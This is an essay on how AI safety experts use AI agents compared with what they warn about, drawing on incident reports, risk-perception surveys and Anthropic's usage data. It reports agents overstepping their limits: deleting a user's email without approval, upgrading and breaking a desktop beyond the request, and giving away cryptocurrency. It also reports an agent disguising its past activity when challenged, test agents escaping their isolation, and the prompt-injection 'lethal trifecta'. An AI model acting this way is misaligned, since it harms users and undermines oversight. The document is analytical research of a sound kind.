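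Yue's posts show that she told the agent afterwards that it had been deleting her emails and that she couldn't stop it until she killed the processes, so it did delete some. The commands in her screenshot targeted old mail and spared the messages on the keep list, so "entire inbox" is an overstatement. The only number these outlets quote from her posts is the agent's claim that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The agent could be wrong about what it did, and its count combines trashed messages with archived ones, which stay in the account. The best-supported version is that the agent moved many old emails, perhaps hundreds, to the trash or the archive. It's unclear from these reports whether Yue recovered the trashed ones, but Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have lost very little.

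The agent's apology is also poor evidence because Yue's question restated the instruction. She asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, and it answered that it did and had violated the rule. That answer doesn't fit well with her view that the instruction had disappeared from the record, but the model could have produced it without any trace of the original. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent then saved a new rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. A rule in a memory file may last longer than one in a chat, but the model can still fail to follow it.

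When another user asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she answered "Rookie mistake tbh". She wrote that she had become overconfident because the routine had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, adds that Yue said in another post that the agent had gained her trust on unimportant mail. Landymore also reports that Meta has barred employees from using OpenClaw on work machines, but Yue was using a personal agent on personal email, and none of these reports suggests that she broke a rule.

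Her diagnosis seems right. Compaction happens only when the record gets too long. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger it, neither weeks of success there nor another year of it would have been evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

The agent also did not need any of the permissions it used to do the damage. To suggest what to delete, it only had to read the mail, and Gmail lets users grant a program read-only access. In a comment on the Krebs on Security article, Josh Devon, who had released a security extension for OpenClaw, recommended software that intercepts each command before it runs and blocks forbidden ones, instead of relying on instructions to the agent. Either measure would have worked even if the agent had forgotten everything Yue told it.

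### Buck Shlegeris's desktop

In 2024 an agent disabled a computer belonging to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. Redwood works on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are badly misaligned. In a later interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said he mostly thinks about a situation in which an AI company runs perhaps 100,000 AIs in parallel, each about 15 times as fast as a person, and they do almost all the work that its human researchers used to do.

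His own setup was much more modest. He had a small program that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop and see the results. He wanted to reach his desktop computer but didn't know its address on the local network, so he asked the agent to find it and connect. He then walked away and forgot that the agent was running. He mentions no sandbox or permission prompts in his post about the incident, which Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes at length.

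Ten minutes later Shlegeris came back and found that the agent had connected to the desktop and kept going. It had looked around the system and decided to upgrade several programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated why. After the upgrade finished, the machine still wasn't using the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings that control how the computer starts. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the desktop would no longer boot.

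Neowin says the updates were partly what Shlegeris had asked for and suggests a programming error or a misread command. But in the request he quotes, Shlegeris asked only for a connection. Anthropic later listed overeager actions of this kind among its threat models. This was a fairly pure example, because nobody had planted an instruction and each step followed fairly sensibly from the one before.

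Shlegeris could have stopped the agent when he came back, so his decision to let it continue is more informative than his decision to start it. It mainly shows that he didn't much mind what happened to the desktop. Suppose repairing it would take $200 worth of his time and watching the agent was worth $20 to him. Letting it continue would make sense if he put the chance of a breakdown below 10%. But he also got a good story about an overeager agent, which is worth more to someone in his job than to most people. If the story was worth $200 to him, he would have had no reason to intervene even if he was certain the machine would break. We can therefore infer very little from his amusement about how reliable he thought the agent was.

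He kept using agents after the accident. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), he describes using Claude Code to edit four hours of footage from three cameras. This fits with his research, which assumes that people will keep using AI systems they can't fully trust. A critic could fairly ask why he hadn't applied the field's own remedies, such as monitoring, to the agent on his laptop. He probably didn't because control research aims to prevent catastrophes, and this agent was unlikely to do anything worse than waste his afternoon.

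### Sam Altman's two hours

Altman's case involves no reported accident. When he began using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he resolved not to give it full access to his computer. He told developers at a question-and-answer session in January 2026 that he kept to this for about two hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. An unsigned summary of the event, Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), adds that once he gave Codex full access, he never turned it off. That is plausible, but the summary is a weak source. Neither account mentions a sandbox or a separate machine.

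He gave in because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things", and he expected that other users were doing the same. He also used the story to warn that these tools are so convenient, and fail so rarely, that people will slide into trusting them and hoping for the best, although the failures may be catastrophic. As models improve, security gaps or alignment problems could then go unnoticed for weeks or months. He thought the security infrastructure to prevent this didn't exist yet and suggested building it would make a great start-up.

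Unlike most people who describe their habits, Altman addressed both the probability of a loss and its size. He thinks the probability is low and the loss may be enormous, but that doesn't settle whether the use is worth the risk. A one-in-a-million weekly chance of a $10 million loss costs $10 a week on average, less than almost any useful agent is worth. If the loss is $1 billion, the average cost is $1,000 a week, and using the agent could be a bad gamble even though failures are very rare.

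Two hours of good behaviour can't show that failures are rare enough. If Codex took 200 actions in that time and all were harmless, Altman could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1.5% per action. He may have known more, because OpenAI can collect data on how Codex performs for its many users and staff. But the reason he gave was his impression of the agent at work.

Altman's confession may not reveal his private view, because he sells Codex, and a story in which even its cautious chief executive couldn't resist it is good publicity. His behaviour also fits at least two explanations. He may have learned from the two hours that his earlier caution was excessive, or he may still have thought full access unwise but found the restrictions too tedious. His continued worry about sliding into trust suggests the second is at least partly true. Either way, the confession doesn't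 show that he thinks full access is safe.

### Simon Willison's sandboxes

Willison helped create Django, a widely used web framework, and gave prompt injection its name. His warnings are more specific than those of the other three. In June 2025 he described what he calls the "lethal trifecta", which Krebs on Security summarises. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send information out.

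In an October 2025 talk, he argued for and against using Claude Code's unrestricted option. He concluded that sandboxes were the way to get the benefit without most of the danger.

A sandbox can prevent data theft because the user has to remove only one of the trifecta's three conditions, which is often easy for a coding project. A planted instruction may still fool an agent with no network connection, but the agent can't send anything to the attacker. If the agent needs the network, the user can keep private files out of the sandbox so that there is nothing worth stealing. The agent can still wreck whatever is inside the sandbox, but the user can keep a copy elsewhere.

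Willison has followed this advice himself at least once. Around the start of February 2026, he published notes on running it on his Mac inside Docker, software that keeps a program in a container, separate from the rest of the computer. He reported no accident. About three weeks later, he posted Yue's account on the same blog.

Docker wouldn't have protected Yue's email, because her agent already ran on its own machine and reached the mail through her account. An inbox also meets all three of Willison's conditions: it is full of private data, anyone can send a message to it, and an account that can send mail can send information out. Removing any one of these would take away much of what makes an email agent useful. Sandboxing therefore makes Willison's use of coding agents much more consistent with his warning than it would make using an agent to answer mail.

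### Experts who decline

Some experts refuse to give agents this kind of access, or accept it only on strict conditions. James Wilson, the enterprise technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he isn't comfortable using agents like OpenClaw unless they run in a virtual machine on a separate network, with a firewall that limits what traffic can go in and out. He thinks many people simply install the agent on their laptop and let it run. Several of the LessWrong commenters had set similar limits.

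Wilson has good reason to be cautious, given how people set up OpenClaw. In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking their systems, reports finding hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that users had left open to the internet. Through a misconfigured panel, a stranger could read months of private messages, copy every credential the agent used and change what the agent's owner saw. O'Reilly still expects people to adopt such agents regardless of the security risks, because they are useful.

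Wilson and O'Reilly are guarding mainly against intruders, and Wilson's conditions would still allow him to use an agent every day.

The incidents of summer 2026 gave experts more reason to reconsider. Scientific American describes one in which an agent tried to get code into someone else's software project and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The person in charge of the project rejected the code, and the UK's AI Security Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In July, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, was attacked. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risks, seems to have revised her public view afterwards. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, understood her to think that within six months agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment, in which an AI runs outside its developers'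 control. The discussion also included doubts that most routes from a rogue deployment to a takeover would be open so soon.

Someone could accept Cotra's forecast and keep letting an agent sort their email, because doing so adds almost nothing to the chance of a rogue deployment. If a researcher cut back their agent's access after July, that decision would be easier to interpret, provided they explained which harm they were worried about.

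### Applying the test

An expert's use of an agent conflicts with their warnings only if those warnings cover both that agent and the harm it could cause. The use must also be voluntary and not itself research, and there should be no safeguard that explains why the expert chose to use the agent.

| Case | Does the warning cover this agent? | Does it cover this harm? | Is the choice unexplained by safeguards? | Was the use voluntary and not research? | Real mismatch? |
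|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue, OpenClaw on real inbox | Partly: her paper was about browser agents | No: it was about harmful requests | No: she trusted a trial run and a typed instruction | Yes | No |
| Shlegeris, Claude on desktop | No: he mostly worries about far more capable AIs inside companies | No: the loss was one desktop | Yes: he mentions none | Yes | No |
| Altman, Codex with full access | Yes | Yes: trusting agents without enough security | Yes, as far as the reports go | Yes, though his company sells the agent | Probably |
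| Willison, OpenClaw in Docker | Yes | Yes: theft of private data | No: he used a container | Yes, though he also writes about such tools | No |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. A stricter reader could take Yue's paper as a warning that training a model to behave well doesn't make it a trustworthy agent, which would cover her inbox. Her case would still fail the third condition, because she thought she had a safeguard. She was wrong about the safeguard, but that doesn't show she never believed in the danger. A reader could also argue that Shlegeris's concern about untrustworthy AI applies to today's models, but only a very broad reading would make it a warning about broken desktops.

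Altman's case is the least certain because the reports don't describe what was on the computer he let Codex control. If it was a spare machine with nothing important on it, the mismatch would mostly disappear. If it was the computer he uses to run OpenAI, other people's confidential information was probably at risk too, and the mismatch would be worse than he admitted. Even then, he went against his resolve and said so, which isn't hypocrisy in the strict sense.

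So the only probable mismatch between words and actions is the executive's. Of the two safety researchers, the first appears overconfident and the second unbothered, but neither had told other people to avoid what they then did themselves.

### Which stories become public

All four cases are public because the people involved chose to talk about them. Ahmed notes that Yue had a modest following on social media, but her post drew close to 10 million views. Much of its appeal was the contrast between her job and her accident. If a dentist had lost the same emails, few people would have heard about it. Accidents become famous partly because they make an expert look inconsistent, so a collection of famous accidents will make experts look more inconsistent than they are.

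News of an accident can also spread because the loss is large or the story is absurd. Landymore mentions a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group who claims to have lost $450,000 after giving an OpenClaw agent its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. A stranger begged for money in a reply, and the agent gave away all its tokens. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the software engineer Chris Boyd connected an agent to his text messages, it began sending more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts.

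Collections of incidents have the same bias by design. The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses, so it has no entries for agents that handled email correctly. Its entry on Yue relies on a single news article, and editors added it almost four months after the event. The number of entries depends on how often agents fail, but also on what journalists cover and when editors add it.

Success stories are selected in the opposite direction. OpenClaw's website displays admiring posts from users, including one whose agents cleared 10,000 emails from an inbox on the first day, probably many times more than Yue's agent removed. Her case was an accident because she noticed the deletions as they happened and hadn't approved them. A user who clears 10,000 emails in a day can't have read many of them, and may not find out for months whether something important was among them.

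Published stories can make accidents seem far more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 experts each run a personal agent for a year and 20 of them have a serious accident. One in four of those 20 posts about it, and so does one in 200 of the 980 who had an uneventful year. That produces about five accident reports and five good reports, so half of the stories involve an accident even though only 2% of users had one. We would also expect five published accidents if only 100 experts used agents and 20 of them had accidents, a rate of 20%. To tell these situations apart, we would need to know how many experts use agents, and nobody has counted them.

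The kind of harm also affects who speaks up. Yue and Shlegeris were able to tell their stories with some humour because the emails and the desktop were their own. A researcher whose agent leaked a colleague's medical details would have good reasons to keep quiet, including the colleague's privacy and perhaps a lawyer's advice. Accidents that harm others matter most for judging whether experts impose risks on other people, but they are probably the least likely to become public. The known cases may therefore make experts seem more considerate of others than they are, while also exaggerating how often experts have accidents.

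Refusals are even less visible, because an expert who never installs OpenClaw has nothing to report. We know about Wilson's conditions only because a journalist quoted him.

Selection also affects the explanations people give afterwards. Yue called herself overconfident after she saw the agent delete her mail. If the real inbox had been slightly smaller, the same decision might have turned out well, and she might have recommended the routine to her colleagues. Many researchers may have had the same confidence and typed the same instruction without an accident, and so have never described themselves as overconfident.

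Yue's well-documented case shows that someone who works on alignment for a living can know that agents misbehave, take several precautions and still rely on one that fails. A single case can't show how common this is among researchers. Finding out would require asking a broad sample of them what they let their agents do, including the many who have had no incident to report.

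## Surveys: how experts judge risk and what AI safety researchers fear

A survey can reach researchers who have never posted about their agents, including those who refuse to use one. Psychologists have used surveys to measure risk perception since the 1970s, partly because they doubted that behaviour alone could show which risks people accept.

### Voluntary risk

The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to infer the public's attitude to risk from its behaviour. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, and compared them with rough estimates of what each activity was worth to people. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great from activities it chooses as from those it can't avoid. By this ratio, someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance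 of dying in an hour of skiing would accept only a one-in-a-billion chance from an hour of living near a power station.

In the earlier example, a researcher who tolerates a 4% weekly chance of losing their own files would then object to a company that exposed its customers to more than 0.004%. That figure is only illustrative, because Starr was comparing deaths across a whole country. But if he was even roughly right, a researcher who takes risks at home and demands strict rules for products behaves much as other people do.

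Starr assumed that people had accepted the risks they lived with. But people may drive dangerous cars because they can't afford safer ones or don't know about the danger. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked people directly, in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978).

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, who judged 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013, with almost the same instructions and 75 people from across the United States (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

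Some participants judged only benefits and others only risks. Those who judged risks ranked the 30 activities by the chance of dying from each. They gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

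Finally, they rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill can prevent harm. They also covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people feel gut-level dread of it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

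Ratings on many of these scales were correlated. In 2013, for example, the correlation between how involuntary a hazard seemed and how controllable it seemed was −0.80, so people mostly thought they could control the risks they chose. Fischhoff's group used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many related ratings, and found two. Hazards scored high on "dread" if they seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and high on "unknown" if they seemed new, involuntary and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* made these two factors famous. By then, the dread factor also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits.

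Some of the average ratings from 2013 show how the factors differ:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Unknown to those exposed (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Skiing | 29 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

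People saw food colouring as poorly understood but not frightening, while they rated nuclear power high on dread. People ranked the 30 risks in much the same order 35 years later, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies.

AI was not on the list, but two kinds of AI risk would probably be rated very differently. An agent that sorts a researcher's mail is new, but the researcher chose it, feels able to stop it and expects it to kill nobody. A misaligned superintelligence would also be new, but it would be involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to everyone. The answer to a single question about "the risk of AI" would depend on which of these the respondent had in mind.

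People don't always want to reduce the risks they rate as high. In 1978, the correlation between how risky a hazard seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be was 0.66 to 0.75. In 2013 it was at most 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero in a study this small. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but participants on average said this risk was about right. That average may combine people who wanted much less risk with others who would have allowed more. Motor vehicles scored 50, and participants who had judged risks thought they should be nearly eight times safer. Steve Yegge's attitude resembles the 2013 response to handguns, since he calls unrestricted agents dangerous and runs them anyway.

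### Whether experts judge risk better

Slovic's group also gave these tasks to 15 people who worked professionally on risk. *Rating the Risks* compares them with League members, students and members of the Active Club, a club for business people. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest of the 30 risks, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the other groups did, and judged surgery, X-rays, swimming and electric power riskier than the other groups did.

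The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' average risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts simply took risk to mean yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But ratings of dread and lethality, and participants' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, together predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly.

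Nuclear power shows how much the guesses about disasters mattered. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same decade, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. That figure excludes later deaths, such as those from cancer, so some respondents may have been less wrong than they appear.

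Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. This challenges the popular view, which came from results like those above, that experts go by the numbers and the public by its feelings. Many of the nine studies hadn't measured accuracy. The experts also tended to differ from the lay participants in age, sex and education, which themselves affect risk ratings. In a later study of the millennium bug, for example, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay participants, and the experts were ten years younger on average.

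Wright, Bolger and Rowe say in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that before 2002 only Slovic's study of 15 experts had tested whether experts judge the size of risks more accurately than lay people. They ran a second test, in which insurance underwriters and university students judged life-threatening events. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups overestimated in similar ways.

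The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg attacked the popular view more directly. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that experts' ratings have the same structure and level as the public's, except when the experts are responsible for managing the risk, which they then rate as drastically smaller. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 example in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation gave low ratings to every hazard from nuclear technology but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. If their knowledge of radiation had reassured them about nuclear technology, it should have reassured them about radon too, unless they had good reasons to think radon worse.

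Some of this dispute is about what "structure" means. Slovic's experts rated the hazards much as lay people did on dread, control and the other characteristics, and the same two factors appeared in their answers, but their risk scores didn't depend on those characteristics. Sjöberg also objected that the two-factor model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. This and the nearly perfect predictions in *Rating the Risks* can both be true, because those predictions were for group averages, and averaging removes the disagreements between individuals. Likewise, an average for AI safety researchers would be a poor guide to what any one of them thinks about the agent on their laptop.

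The best-matched comparison is *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), in which 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all men from the same military academy, rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots' ratings correlated better with the recorded frequencies, averaging 0.29 compared with −0.04 for the trainees. The pilots also rated rare events lower, giving birdstrikes 30, for example, while the trainees gave them 46. Among equally frequent incidents, the pilots gave higher ratings to those more likely to injure or kill, so they apparently judged risk by both probability and severity. The published percentages are consistent with a record of only 81 incidents, which is too few to show exactly how common the rarest kinds are.

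Thomson and colleagues then asked the pilots and trainees whether they would take the risky option in five hypothetical situations. In one, an electrical generator has failed and the pilot can return to base or go far out of the way to collect casualties. In another, bad weather is closing in and waiting would mean missing a flight home. Across both groups, the more hours someone had flown, the more often they chose the risky option (a correlation of 0.42).

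The researchers suggest that improved skill had made the experienced pilots overconfident. But some of their risky choices might make sense for a pilot with 2,400 hours and not for one with 55. Age could also matter, since the experienced pilots were about eleven years older than the novices. The researchers think this is unlikely because another study found that crash patterns didn't change between pilots' forties and early sixties, but nearly everyone in their own study was under 40. Whatever the cause, the same group can be better than novices at judging danger and more willing to accept it. A safety researcher who runs an agent with broad permissions may therefore understand its failures better than people who are shocked by the choice.

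Pilots also learn from failures in a way that agent users mostly can't. After each accident in the Turkish army's fleet, a committee investigates, apportions blame among causes such as pilot error and maintenance, and sends its report to every unit. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that experts' probability judgements are often invalid when the experts lack relevant data or feedback on outcomes. A researcher who uses a coding agent every day quickly learns how often it edits the wrong file, but may never find out that it has leaked a credential, and can't learn the probability of human extinction from experience. As researchers gain expertise, they are therefore likely to judge the risk of small accidents accurately long before they can do the same for the largest ones.

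### How fields and employers affect ratings

Experts also disagree with each other, partly depending on where they work. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Even after the analysis controlled for research field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

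*Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found similar differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were also sharply split over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, although these studies are among their main tools.

A single survey can't show whether a job changes people's views or people choose jobs that suit the views they already hold, though both probably happen. Slovic later argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Forecasting the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built is well past those limits, so a survey of AI researchers should record who pays them.

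### What AI researchers say they fear

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the larger surveys of machine-learning researchers, conducted in September and October 2019, before the present generation of agents. The survey went to 3,030 people with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 68% thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority. The top five problems they thought companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years included bias in criminal justice, unsafe self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, loss of privacy and mass surveillance. They gave less importance than the American public did to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Their concerns in 2019 were therefore mainly about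 failures in particular applications.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about more extreme dangers. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and prominent researchers' public estimates of it range from almost zero to 99%. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the conferences in the 2019 survey. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

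| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

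Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. Someone can hold both views, taking a risk seriously while thinking that others exaggerate it.

The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. The published percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 answers, so the 9.3% who were safety researchers would be eight people. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so seven of them probably rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, the programme that funded the survey. If three of the seven had given ratings one point lower on self-preservation drives, the gap between them and the academics would have disappeared. The gap over turning AIs off is far larger and would remain after several such changes, but it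 is still based on a few people from a narrow background.

Beliefs fell into two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. They also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could simply turn off a badly behaved AI. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives and wanted more caution.

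The survey also tested how well people knew AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

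Field suggests from this that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

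An experiment within the survey gives some further reason to doubt Field's explanation. Each participant read a short text, chosen at random from four. They included a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that any of the texts had an effect. Reading for under five minutes can't match years of study, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that a quick introduction to the arguments won't make many sceptics worried.

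Nuclear specialists and AI safety researchers seem to judge the risks in their own fields differently. Sjöberg found that experts minimise the risks they are responsible for managing, whereas AI safety researchers rate catastrophic AI risk higher than their colleagues do. The most likely reason is selection. People who become nuclear engineers probably think nuclear power is safe enough, while those who go into AI safety probably do so thinking AI isn't. The nuclear engineer's counterpart may be an engineer at an AI company. This would fit Field's survey, in which industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, though there were only about 14 of them.

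### Present agents and future systems

Most of the statements in Field's survey are about advanced AI, and none is about giving an agent access to a mailbox. They measure fear of misalignment, not of honest mistakes, overeager actions or prompt injection.

The statement about turning AIs off comes closest to everyday use, which makes the two subjects easy to confuse. Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone, but she could run to the computer and kill the program. Someone who strongly disagrees that we can *always* turn off a badly behaved AI is probably imagining a system that would resist or would have copied itself elsewhere, and can still count on being able to shut down an agent at home. The two subjects may be getting closer, since test agents escaped from their isolated environments in summer 2026, but most respondents to Field's survey answered before OpenClaw existed and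 can't have had it in mind.

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. One thinks an agent with access to their email has a 20% chance of leaking something within a year, and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. They would give the same answer to a survey about existential risk, but only the first would have an obvious reason to keep agents away from their email.

### Asking about fears and use together

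A more useful survey would ask the same safety researchers what they fear and how they run their agents. It would specify the agent and the period, as in "What is the chance that the agent you use most will expose another person's private information in the next twelve months?" It would ask separately how bad that would be, because people may combine probability and severity when they rate "risk", as the pilots seem to have done. It would also ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe, to show whether researchers who fear one outcome more also tend to fear the other more.

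Questions about behaviour would have to be equally specific. "Do you use AI agents?" would group someone who runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine with someone who has turned off every permission prompt on their main computer. The survey would need to ask which accounts the agent can reach, whether it can send or delete without approval, whose information is in those accounts, and whether the respondent's employer expects them to use it. It should also include people who have refused to use an agent, and ask whether they refused out of fear, principle or lack of interest.

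It would also help to ask about benefits. The psychologist Elke Weber and her colleagues describe willingness to take a risk with a simple equation, which Fox-Glassman and Weber summarise:

RT = PB − b × PR

RT is how willing someone is to take the risk, PB is the benefit they perceive, PR is the risk they perceive, and b is how much weight they give that risk. Suppose two researchers each rate an unrestricted agent 6 for benefit and 4 for risk. If b is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, their willingness is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 and 6 − 1.5 × 4 = 0, so they behave differently even though they agree about the danger. A survey could estimate each person's b by asking them to rate willingness, benefit and risk for several activities.

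The results could then show why some researchers run unrestricted agents while others use sandboxes, which the public cases can't. If those who run unrestricted agents gave much lower probabilities of a leak, the two groups would differ in their beliefs about the risk. If both groups gave the same probabilities, their different choices would have to come from benefits, tolerance for risk or how much they care about the people whose mail is in the account. Starr's distinction suggests also asking respondents whether they would accept the same chance of a leak if a colleague's agent, rather than their own, put their private messages at risk. Respondents who would object to the colleague's agent but run a similar one on shared mail are making an exception for themselves.

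The order of the survey's questions would matter. Andreoni and Sanchez found signs that people adjust their stated beliefs to excuse selfish choices, so a researcher who has just admitted to giving an agent full access might describe it as safer than they think it is. To test for this, half the respondents, chosen at random, could estimate the risks before describing their own use, and the other half afterwards. If those who described their use first gave lower risk estimates, some of their confidence would be justification after the fact. The survey should also be anonymous, so respondents feel free to report accidents that harmed other people.

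A survey would need far more than seven safety researchers. If two out of seven reported a serious accident, the true rate among researchers like them could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. With 40 out of 200, the range would narrow to roughly 15% to 26%, if the respondents were typical. They might not be, since people with a good story or a strong opinion about an agent would be the most likely to reply.

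Even honest respondents would struggle to answer some questions. Few people could say how many permission prompts they approved last month or how many of those they read, but the software that showed the prompts may have kept a count.

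## Usage records: how oversight changes as people gain experience

In 2026 Anthropic published several analyses of Claude Code's records of permission prompts, approvals and interruptions. As people gain experience with the agent, they check fewer of its steps in advance. It is less clear whether they have learned which steps matter or have stopped worrying.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, plus nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on the company's models. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the sessions, so Claude classified the content and they studied the totals.

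Anthropic measured the effect of experience among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

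Some of the rise may have occurred because people who like auto-approve are also more likely to become heavy users, which would increase the share even if nobody changed their settings. The study came out on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since September, weekends included. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to switch it on. Anthropic notes that the interruptions may reflect experienced users attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

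Experience doesn't lead to more delegation in every product. For the chat service Claude.ai, Anthropic (2026) found in its March *Economic Index report* that people who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work through it with the model. Anthropic also warns of survivorship bias, because people who signed up and then quit aren't in the sample. The same bias must affect Claude Code's usage records, since someone whose agent wiped a disk in session 30 may stop using it before session 750.

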